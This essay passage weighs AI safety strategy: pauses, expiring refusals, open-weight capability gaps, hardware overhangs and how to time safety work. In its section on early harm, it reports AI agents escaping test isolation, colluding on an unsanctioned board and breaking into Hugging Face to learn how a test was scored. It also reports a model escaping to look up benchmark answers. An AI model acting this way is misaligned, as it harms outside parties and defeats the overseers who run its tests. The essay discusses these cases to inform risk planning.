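The last reply depends on how much developers differ. Suppose that without a delay, a careful leader is certain to be first and its system has a 50% chance of taking over. A careless rival's system has a 70% chance, and both chances fall by a tenth each year. Delaying the leader by six months lowers its system's chance to 47.4%, but the overall risk rises if the delay gives the rival more than about a 14% chance of arriving first. If the rival's system has only a 55% chance of taking over, because the unsolved problem would defeat almost anyone, the delay still lowers the overall risk unless the rival's chance of arriving first exceeds 54%.

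The first reply depends on the size of the lead, and people can now measure part of it. Some companies release *open-weight* models, publishing the files so that anyone can run and modify them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, scored these models on a common index and found when a public closed model had first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap has moved up and down without closing steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind some months later.

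The gap in hacking skill is wider. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months for 2025 models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated six to seven months for a newer model.

These figures don't measure how far careful developers lead careless ones. Closed laboratories may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the real lead longer. Some open-weight developers take precautions, and a careless company might keep its weights closed and be only weeks behind. Still, a leader who counted on the six months that Larsen and colleagues assumed might now have only half that. In Greenblatt's Plan C, the leading company spends two to nine months of its lead on safety, and a lead that short would be near the bottom of that range.

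Much depends on how a measure slows the leader. In *Slowing AI*, Stein-Perlman gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would let other laboratories catch up. More expensive computing power would slow everyone about equally, while restricting the spread of ideas would slow the followers more, because they borrow from the leaders. Larsen and colleagues thought that slowing only the most cautious laboratories could do more harm than good if success depends mainly on scale, but that slower publishing across the whole field would help in nearly every case.

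A pause can also have the opposite effect. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, warns that it could entrench the leading laboratories by stopping others from catching up, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. He also expects a pause on new models, but not on sales, to start a scramble for customers before the pause ends. A proposal for a pause therefore has to specify what stops and for whom before anyone can tell whether the leaders' advantage will grow or shrink.

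### Blocks that expire

A developer can train its models to refuse dangerous requests, or remove dangerous material from their training data. Either measure holds misuse back only until someone else releases an equally capable model without it.

In one such case, the American government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched the hacking skill of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. Any refusal to help with hacking that Anthropic had built into Opus 4.6 therefore gave about four months' protection against an attacker willing to switch models.

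In October 2026, Moonshot tried to limit what its own open release would add. It had noticed that Kimi's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach the model to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the remedy. Moonshot removed security-related material from the training text and from the tasks on which the model practised, but kept the general coding tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and three attempts at each to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores of two other open-weight models on the same test:

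| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the material undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It also made less difference to attackers than the 9.5-point drop suggests, since they could already download DeepSeek's model. The removal kept the best open-weight score from rising from 85.7% to 90.5%. Anyone can modify the published files, so a capable group could train some of the missing skill back in. Moonshot had released K3 under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, but a licence is more likely to deter a company than a criminal.

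Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the frontier of hacking ability further with open weights. It justified the release by saying K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. If Moonshot keeps applying that test, its limit will rise three months after a closed developer releases a stronger model, so the test delays the release of more capable open weights but doesn't cap their hacking ability.

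Governments could make such blocks last longer. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) mentions draft Chinese export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that look for software flaws. The draft may not cover open-weight models, but if China applied such rules to them, the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models could widen again.

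Barak, a computer scientist with posts at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that open models are improving so steadily that developers won't always be able to keep dangerous knowledge from people who want it. He regards models' refusals to help with biological and similar weapons as a way to "buy time", which people should use to build defences that will still work once the refusals fail. His examples are early detection of new viruses, fast vaccines, better protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

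In the running example, refusals that only postpone A leave the chance of survival at 30.7%. But if defenders use the time to cut A's odds to 20%, that chance rises by 4.4 percentage points, a third of what a permanent block would gain.

A delay of four to seven months is long enough to patch a lot of software but not to build a vaccine industry. But the delay restarts with each new generation of closed models. Defenders who can use a closed model, or even read its test results, learn several months early what the public will be able to do. This is a reason to give defenders early access and to judge a restriction by how much defensive work they finish while it lasts.

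### Restricting access and spreading it

Barak worries most that a remedy for one danger can make another worse. He contrasts *control*, meaning measures such as keeping the best models for governments and trusted companies, with *distribution*, meaning wide access to AI and openness about how governments and laboratories use it. Control makes misuse harder, but it also gives a few people far better AI than everyone else has, which makes it easier for them to seize power. Distribution makes such a seizure harder but misuse easier.

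In the invented table used earlier to order the routes, misuse had an 8% chance and seizure of power a 12% chance. Suppose a government halves the chance of misuse by closing the best models to the public. If that also raises the chance of seizure of power above about 15.7%, the policy makes survival less likely. No one can estimate either change to within a few points, so a restriction with a small estimated benefit may well be harmful.

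A block on misuse could lead to a war that neither side wanted, as one of Barak's scenarios illustrates. A terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does significant but limited damage. The American government panics and restricts all new models to the laboratories' own research and to national security. China gives up open-weight models and begins a secret programme. Rumours and fear drive both sides, as they did in the race for the hydrogen bomb, until one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first. Each step is believable, though a chain this long is unlikely to happen exactly as told.

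Turchin and Denkenberger worry that if people delay superintelligence for decades, nothing will be able to stop thousands of amateur biologists from making pathogens. They discuss one possible answer, an "AI Nanny", which is a limited system that would watch over the world and prevent such catastrophes. They warn that unifying the world under such a system could easily go wrong and produce an oppressive global dictatorship.

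Supporters of distribution also have evidence from an actual attack. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against a break-in in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Barak replies to that kind of worry by predicting that AI will do the tedious work small institutions neglect, such as installing patches and monitoring their networks constantly. He thinks AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers in computer security, although attackers may adopt it sooner, but he is less sure about biological weapons.

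Barak also wants restrictions, but narrow ones aimed at measurable risks, together with close monitoring. Monitoring could deter a North Korean intelligence officer from trying an American model, because he would risk exposing his whole operation and not just being refused. Some people object that the strongest models are too dangerous for the public even with monitoring, and should stay inside the laboratories and the security services. Barak answers that those are the riskiest places to use AI, so a model that is safe enough for them should be safe enough to share behind good safeguards. This is a fair argument for models that people use through a company's servers, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, since nobody can monitor a model running on someone else's computer.

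A plan can also restrict AI development while giving many people access to the results. Barak was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040 calls for complete openness about research and broad use of AI. He would also give legislatures, courts and journalists strong models to help them monitor the executive branch. Restricting development would concentrate less power with these measures than without them.

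### Computing power that piles up

A pause in AI training can create risks later if factories keep making chips. The chips accumulate into a *hardware overhang*, a stock of cheap and powerful computing hardware that developers can use for AI once the pause ends.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and governments ban large runs for three years. The first run after the ban can use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. A dangerous system that needs exactly that much would have taken three years to become possible anyway, so the ban doesn't delay it. The ban only removes the two generations of weaker models that people would have studied and adapted to first.

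That is the extreme case. Developers learn from each generation of models, so they would probably need time to make good use of an eightfold increase. A pause might also reduce the demand for chips, although companies would still want them to run existing models. Governments could soften the jump by raising the limit one doubling at a time.

McAleese worries more about the number of possible developers than about the jump. As hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence. Small teams may have no safety staff, inspectors are less likely to know about them, and a race with many entrants is harder to stop. At worst, anyone with a personal computer could build one, and a step risk that a few laboratories faced once would become a state risk.

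He considers two remedies. Leading laboratories could buy so much hardware that one of them is sure to be first, but that might make the danger arrive sooner. Slowing hardware progress would avoid this, but chipmakers have strong reasons to resist. A third proposal, which he finds more feasible than slowing hardware, would limit large amounts of computing power to trustworthy organisations. This would keep the number of developers small, which would raise Barak's worry about a privileged few.

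### Early harm as a warning

AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

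OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR investigated, and the US Senate heard testimony on incidents involving AI agents. In November, California sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But the response has been uneven. The White House now has a voluntary framework for checking some closed models for hacking risk, but The Next Web reports that it does not so far cover open ones, even though Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment in August, to look for a benchmark's answers online.

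If OpenAI's isolation had worked, there would have been no break-in, no lawsuit and perhaps less interest from the Senate. This example bears on the question behind Cappelen and colleagues' Crucial Scenario, which is whether preventing small failures leaves people less prepared for large ones. A block on A that prevents every early accident might make B more likely simply because nobody has been frightened into acting.

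The effect is probably real but unreliable. Barak notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 and slowly to climate change, and he fears that AI may be more like climate change, with harms that are spread out, gradual and politically contested. In that case, even a series of accidents might change little. The response can also be wrong, as in his scenario where a limited attack sets off a secret arms race. These are further reasons not to leave a small route open for the sake of the warning.

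A warning can also come without the harm. The pre-deployment tests that Larsen and colleagues want would provide one, since the developer would stop before anyone got hurt. The events of July fell between such a test and an accident. The agents did real damage to another company's security, but during an evaluation and for a trivial purpose, and that was enough to bring in investigators and a state government.

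A failure can serve as this kind of warning only if people see it. Barak expects warning signs before any takeover, because today's models fail in ways related to their task and don't pursue hidden goals. He calls this *bounded misalignment* and argues that it lets developers use one AI model to monitor another without fearing that the two will collude. The July agents' failure was related to their task, since they were trying to find out how the test was scored. But hundreds of them cooperated in breaking the rules, which fits poorly with his argument that developers needn't fear collusion. Barak also recommends monitoring models throughout training, so that researchers catch scheming when it first appears and the model is still bad at hiding it.

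Barak argues that failures can more easily go unnoticed in closed settings, whereas millions of users might spot a problem in a widely available model. A block that confines the strongest models to a few laboratories can therefore prevent misuse but also remove warnings of failures.

The simplest remedy is for a block's operator to publish what it stops. The October remark by Anthropic's chief executive about possible bioweapons attempts was a small example. If a filter stops a hundred attempts and nobody reports them, it protects people only while it works. If its operator reports them, other developers and governments can prepare for when it fails.

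### Blocks that hold several routes

A measure that makes several routes harder at once is less likely to let the next route cause the catastrophe instead. In the earlier example, where A had a 30% chance and B an independent 20%, removing A raised survival from 56% to 80%. Halving both chances would raise it only to 76.5%, but would leave less danger in 2034.

Barak names several measures that he thinks would help in most of his scenarios. Better alignment and control of AI would make a takeover less likely, and governments also need both before they can trust AI to check on officials. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would obstruct both a terrorist and a rogue AI like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, the AI creates a virus so that desperate people will give it computing power. Laws against AI surveillance would make it harder to seize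 power and might also, less directly, slow the loss of ordinary people's influence.

Shared defences can fail together. Barak suggests that if AI guards many computer systems, securing them all may partly come down to securing one common layer of AI. That would be efficient, but a flaw in the layer would expose every system behind it, and a misaligned AI in the layer would already be inside the defences. The 76.5% figure assumes that the measure works against each route independently. If the measure either halves the risk from both routes or fails against both, the gain depends on the single probability that it works.

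Before backing a block, a funder or an official can ask:

- Which developers would it slow, and how far behind them is the next one?
- When will someone offer the same capability without the restriction, and which defence will be working by then?
- Who would have more power once it was in force, and who could check them?
- Would chips, money or secret research pile up while it lasted, and how would it end?
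- Who would hear about the attempts and failures it stopped?
- How many percentage points could it add to another route before it stopped being worthwhile?

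## Dividing effort between early and late routes

The simplest rule for dividing effort is to work on the earliest route first, then on the next. In the running example, everyone would start on route A, which becomes live in 2029 with a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. They would move to route B later, which becomes live in 2034 with a 56.1% chance.

There are good reasons for this rule. Some work on B can wait, but work on A can't, because nothing people do in 2030 can prevent a catastrophe in 2029. There is also a 30% chance that A causes a catastrophe first, in which case early work on B is wasted.

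But a funder who saves money for B doesn't avoid that waste, because the savings are also useless if A strikes. Waiting helps only if the funder puts the money or people to good use in the meantime, such as on A. The rule is therefore good advice for a team with time for both jobs, which should do A's first, but a poor guide for a team that can do only one. By the survival formula, work on A must remove about 1.6 times as much risk as work on B to be equally valuable.

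### Latest start dates

Preparation time is the number of years between starting work against a route and that work taking effect. The *latest start date* is the date the route becomes live minus the preparation time.

| Work | Route becomes live | Preparation time | Latest start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow work on A | 2029 | 5 years | 2024 |
| Slow work on B | 2034 | 8 years | 2026 |
| Quick work on A | 2029 | 2 years | 2027 |
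| Quick work on B | 2034 | 3 years | 2031 |

The slow work on B has to start a year before the quick work on A, even though B comes five years after A. It is already too late to start the slow work on A, so people whose skills suit only slow work can start on B now without reducing the effort on A.

Some of the slow work is political. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, gives as examples agreements to share power after AGI arrives and reforms to slow-moving institutions. It argues that these are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up sharply. An aligned superintelligence could solve some later problems, but people can't leave these agreements and reforms to it.

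An eight-year project that would lower B's chance of striking by 10 percentage points raises the chance of survival by 7 points if it starts in 2026, because A strikes first in 30% of worlds. If its backers wait until 2029 to see whether A strikes, they avoid wasting their effort, but the project finishes in 2037, too late to help. The danger from A therefore makes the project less valuable but no less urgent. A three-year project would do as much good starting in 2031 as starting now, so its team can spend the years before 2029 on A.

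The earliest-first rule can lower the chance of survival, as a small model illustrates. Ten teams are free in 2026. If five work on A, its chance falls from 30% to 20%, and if all ten do, it falls to 18%. In 2029, the teams working on A move to quick work on B, which cuts B's chance by a fifth however many teams move. If all ten teams start on A, the chance of survival is 45.2%. If five start on A while the other five do slow work that cuts B's chance by another fifth, it is 51.3%. Even if the second five teams were as productive on A as the first, so that all ten cut A's chance to 10%, starting them all on A would give a 49.6% chance of survival, which is still lower than with the split.

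Real deadlines are less certain than this. If B is equally likely to become live in any year from 2030 to 2038, an eight-year project that starts in 2026 has a 56% chance of finishing in time. Starting in 2029 lowers that to 22%, which is much worse but still worth something. The same uncertainty is a reason to start quick work before 2031. A three-year project that starts in 2031 also has only a 56% chance of finishing in time, while one that starts in 2028 has an 89% chance.

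### Which kinds of work to do early

The value of early work also depends on its type. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explains why people should do some kinds early and others later. His reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of seeing distant threats clearly. Someone who spends a decade on AI safety may learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the problem was the critical one, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

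Ord gives four reasons for starting early:

- **Course setting:** if a field is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more from correcting this sooner.
- **Self-improvement:** people can use new skills, influence or a better-run organisation for longer.
- **Growth:** early recruits can recruit others.
- **Serial depth:** some work consists of stages that have to follow one another, like the storeys of a skyscraper.

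He was least certain about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

He concluded that people should begin with course setting (choosing a direction) and growth, then build up flexible resources such as money and political influence, and leave most specialised research until later. He thought it plausible that specialised research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or course setting had ten times as much. He still wanted some early research, partly to find out whether a risk was real and partly to win academic respect.

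This advice suited long timelines. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance by 2040, and he suggested that an early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred later hours of work. A field that grows by 20% a year takes about 25 years to become a hundred times larger. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts past growth in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, at 10–25% a year. In the running example, people doing three-year projects on B have to be in place by 2031. Five years of growth at those rates multiplies the workforce by between 1.6 and 3.1, or between 1.1 and 2.1 after allowing for the chance that A happens first. Recruiting for B can still be worthwhile, but it isn't ten times better than doing the work directly, and there is almost no time left to recruit for A.

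A year after Ord's essay, Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a formal case for prioritizing work on risks that might come early. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problems are, so that each doubling of total work adds about the same chance of success. An extra year of work is then worth less on a problem that will eventually receive a lot of work. Late problems usually receive more work because more people have more time to work on them.

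Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using estimates from colleagues at Oxford. In the median estimates, early AI was only 0.22 times as likely as late AI. But present work on the early problem was 1.5 times as relevant, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplied together, these figures imply that extra work on the early problem is about three times as valuable as extra work on the late one. In a second model, where work on each problem attracts more work, extra work on the late problem is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the true ratio to be between the two models' results. The inputs were rough, and using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

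Cotton-Barratt's appendix extends the method to any two risks. In the running example, blocking B completely would raise the chance of survival by 39.3 percentage points, about three times the 13.2 points from blocking A. If equal teams start on both in 2026 and grow by 20% a year, the team on B will have done about 4.5 times as much work by 2034 as the team on A will have by 2029. On his assumptions, an extra year of work now is then worth about 1.5 times as much on A as on B.

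This is the best argument for favouring the early route, but it doesn't apply to slow work on B. The many people who join the field in 2030 can't make up for an eight-year project that nobody started in 2026. Only people available now can do that project, just as only they can work on A.

### Forethought's estimate of leverage

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027 (short timelines), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long). For each, they ask how much a given effort would achieve if that timeline turned out to be right. They call this *leverage* and treat it separately from how likely the timeline is.

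They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future:

- *Takeover impact* is the cut in the chance of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens.
- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, for example from preventing coups, multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

People who argue for concentrating on short timelines usually point out that risk can be reduced more there. Taylor and MacAskill reply that this is only half of takeover impact, because the future that people save may be worth more on one timeline than on another. They measure the future's value by the probability that it turns out close to the best possible, which they estimate by multiplying four other probabilities. Each cell below gives the figures for 2027, 2035 and 2045 in that order.

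| Chance, if no AI takeover happens | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
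| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor's figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the ranking. By her estimates, the future is worth about 30% more on medium timelines than on short ones, and by MacAskill's about 50% more. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on a medium timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on a short one.

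All of these inputs are judgements. Taylor calls most of her figures "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the chance that people reflect well. Their estimates of the chance that people with good enough values will have power differ by a factor of more than three. Their note gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but the first row of the table accounts for a difference of only 5–8%. Most of the gap comes from the rows on values and reflection, although milder concentration of power is part of their reasoning about values.

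They had expected long timelines to have the most valuable futures. They changed their minds partly because they think China is more likely to lead AI development on long timelines, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely under Chinese leadership. They also say they could have put short timelines first if they had used a slightly different model or done the same exercise on another day.

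To reduce takeover risk, Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should concentrate on short timelines, where they can probably cut the risk by enough to make up for the future being less valuable in those scenarios. They think funders should aim closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027, and because a slower transition would give funders longer to pay for the labour of human-level AI systems. For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour long timelines, where the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher.

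Coefficient Giving's recent experience supports the view that people are scarcer than money. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the grantmaker expects to commit over $1 billion this year to AI safety, security and building up the field, compared with $351 million in 2025, and that the main limit on its impact is its own staff's time. But the grantmaker also argues for spending soon, since organisations need time to hire and plan, and money today is worth more to them than money in two years. A funder focused on risks in 2035 may therefore still need to make grants now.

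Applying the note to routes is an inference, because Taylor and MacAskill compare possible dates for the same development, only one of which will turn out to be right. Routes A and B both lie ahead in the same world, and A may prevent people from ever reaching B. The 30–50% figure therefore can't be used to decide how much more work should go to B than to A. The method of weighting a cut in one risk by the chance of surviving the others does carry over, and the survival formula already uses it. The advice about jobs probably carries over too, so a researcher who can start tomorrow should lean towards A, and a funder who is building organisations should lean towards B.

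### Planning when the dates are uncertain

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay, Ord advises against planning around a single date. He forecasts the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, when the world will be least ready. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a field, writing a book or rising through a government.

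A book takes about five years to have an effect. Ord thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July, he accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value. Such a project can still be the right choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

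A project with a 20% chance of coming too late has to be 1.25 times as valuable as one that takes effect at once to justify the same effort. At 50% it has to be twice as valuable, and at 90% ten times. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should use a higher chance of being too late than Ord does. But some slow projects would still be useful after such a system arrived. A law against seizures of power, for instance, would still matter if nobody had yet taken control.

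Ord also expects a late transition to happen in a very different world. By 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment may have changed public opinion. He therefore advises people who plan for later dates not to tailor their work to today's companies and politicians. A project's value can also depend heavily on the date. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if only two years remain, but that it could be the most important project of all if there are ten.

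The opposing view is that most people should bet on short timelines. A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. They argued that early scenarios are more neglected, riskier and easier to plan for because less will have changed. They also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI took longer, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI came soon.

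Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse, although he notes that nobody can build a community at the last minute. In favor of planning for a late transition, he says that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that someone who thinks an early transition would almost certainly be fatal might do more good by preparing for a late one. On balance, he suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one sees a 30% chance of the transition. That is about 2029 for the commenter and about 2033 for Ord, interpolating between the figures Ord gives, so much of their disagreement would remain under this rule.

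The argument that early work remains useful is stronger when a danger arrives later than expected than when it comes by a different route. A method built for 2029 to detect scheming AI will probably still be of some use if the dangerous system arrives in 2034. But filters against biological weapons will do nothing about a slow loss of human influence. When two routes have different causes, people can't count on work against one to protect them from the other.

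Ord and Delaney both recommend specialisation, so one person doesn't have to spread their effort over every date, as long as people don't all make the same bet. Delaney thinks people inside AI companies and in key government posts should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups make the same forecast. Nobody seems to have measured how much current work is aimed at each date, so people who think one is neglected are partly guessing.

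Funders can also save some money for later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from 2022, models a single funder who splits spending between research and influence over AI developers. It recommends spending between 5% and 35% of capital a year, with the highest rates if AGI is likely by 2030 and making it safe is hard. At the time, funders were spending at most about 3%. In the model, if funders get a warning shortly before AGI arrives and can spend a last 10% of their money in the following six months, the result is 36% better than with no warning. That gain depends on their recognising the warning. Savings can also be lost. The FTX Foundation, which the paper called a crucial funder, collapsed the same year.

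### One route, every route or more time

Besides dividing effort by date, people can choose between blocking one route, delaying AI development as a whole, and doing work that helps against many routes. The table shows how many percentage points each option adds to the chance of survival. The last two columns each change one feature of the running example.

| Intervention | Running example | B comes one year after A | A has a 60% chance |
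|---|---|---|---|
| Block A permanently | 13.2 | 4.4 | 26.3 |
| Delay both routes by two years | 7.5 | 11.4 | 4.3 |
| Cut both routes' odds by a fifth | 11.2 | 13.9 | 11.1 |

Blocking A is best when A is likely to happen and people have a good chance of surviving what follows. Blocking A gains little when B comes too soon for anyone to have made it safer. A general delay does better in that case, because each added year removes more risk from B while B is still very dangerous. If A's odds also fell by a tenth each year, the delay would gain 10.6 points in the running example instead of 7.5.

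A general delay also makes every latest start date later. With two extra years, work on B that takes eight years could begin in 2028 and still finish in time. This supports another comment on *Broad Timelines*, which argued that people working on problems other than alignment are assuming they will have time to finish, and that too few people are trying to lengthen timelines. But work to secure a delay also has a latest start date. If negotiating and enforcing a treaty takes four years, people had to begin by 2025 to postpone a route that becomes live in 2029.

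Work against both routes gains between 11 and 14 points in all three columns, so it is a good choice for someone who doesn't trust the dates or the odds. It looks even better when there are more routes. In the earlier invented table of four routes, misuse had an 8% chance, and blocking it completely would add about 4 points to the chance of getting through 2038. Cutting the odds of all four routes by about 11% would add as much. But if one route accounted for most of the risk, a broad measure would have to reduce that route's odds considerably to match the gain from blocking it completely.

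### A sample allocation

This split is meant for a group of funders, or the field as a whole, at the end of 2026. It assumes that the running example is roughly right and that different people will do different kinds of work. The shares are judgements, and the calculations above support their direction more than their exact size.

| Work | Share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quick work on routes that could become live by about 2030 | 35% | Its latest start date is now or next year, and people who join the field later can't do it |
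| Work that helps against several routes | 25% | It keeps most of its value if the order is wrong |
| Slow work on later routes | 20% | It has to start now, and has a 70% chance of getting past A |
| Preparing for a general delay | 10% | It helps most if the routes come close together, and agreements take years |
| Money and staff time in reserve | 10% | A year of work is worth more near the end, if people recognise it |

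Quick work on later routes gets nothing yet, because the people who could do it are more useful on A until about 2028. Slow work gets less than quick work on early routes, partly because A may lead to catastrophe first and partly because eight-year projects often miss their deadlines. The reserve is the share to cut first, since an organisation that receives money now can hire and train people who will still be there later.

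New evidence about A should change the split. If A's chance rises above B's 56.1%, reducing A's risk by one percentage point becomes worth more than doing the same for B, and some of the money for slow work should move to A. If tests show that A's chance is 10%, slow work on B has a 90% chance of being useful, and a two-year general delay gains more than a permanent block on A.

Either a later or an earlier date for B can be a reason to spend less on the slowest projects today. If B moves to 2039, eight-year projects on it can wait until 2031, so more people should work on A first. If B moves to 2031, it is already too late to start those projects, and their money should go to preparing a delay and to quick work on B, which now has to start by 2028.

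The value of extra work on a route also depends on how much other people spend on it. If each doubling of work adds the same chance of success, then doubling the total work on A halves the value of an extra year of work on it. A large new donor who wants to fund only urgent projects is therefore a reason for everyone else to shift towards slow ones.

An error in a project's estimated preparation time is the finding most likely to go unnoticed. If the work planned for the first two years of an eight-year project takes three, the project will finish in 2035 at the earliest. If B is still expected in 2034, the project's backers should fund only the parts that can be ready by then.
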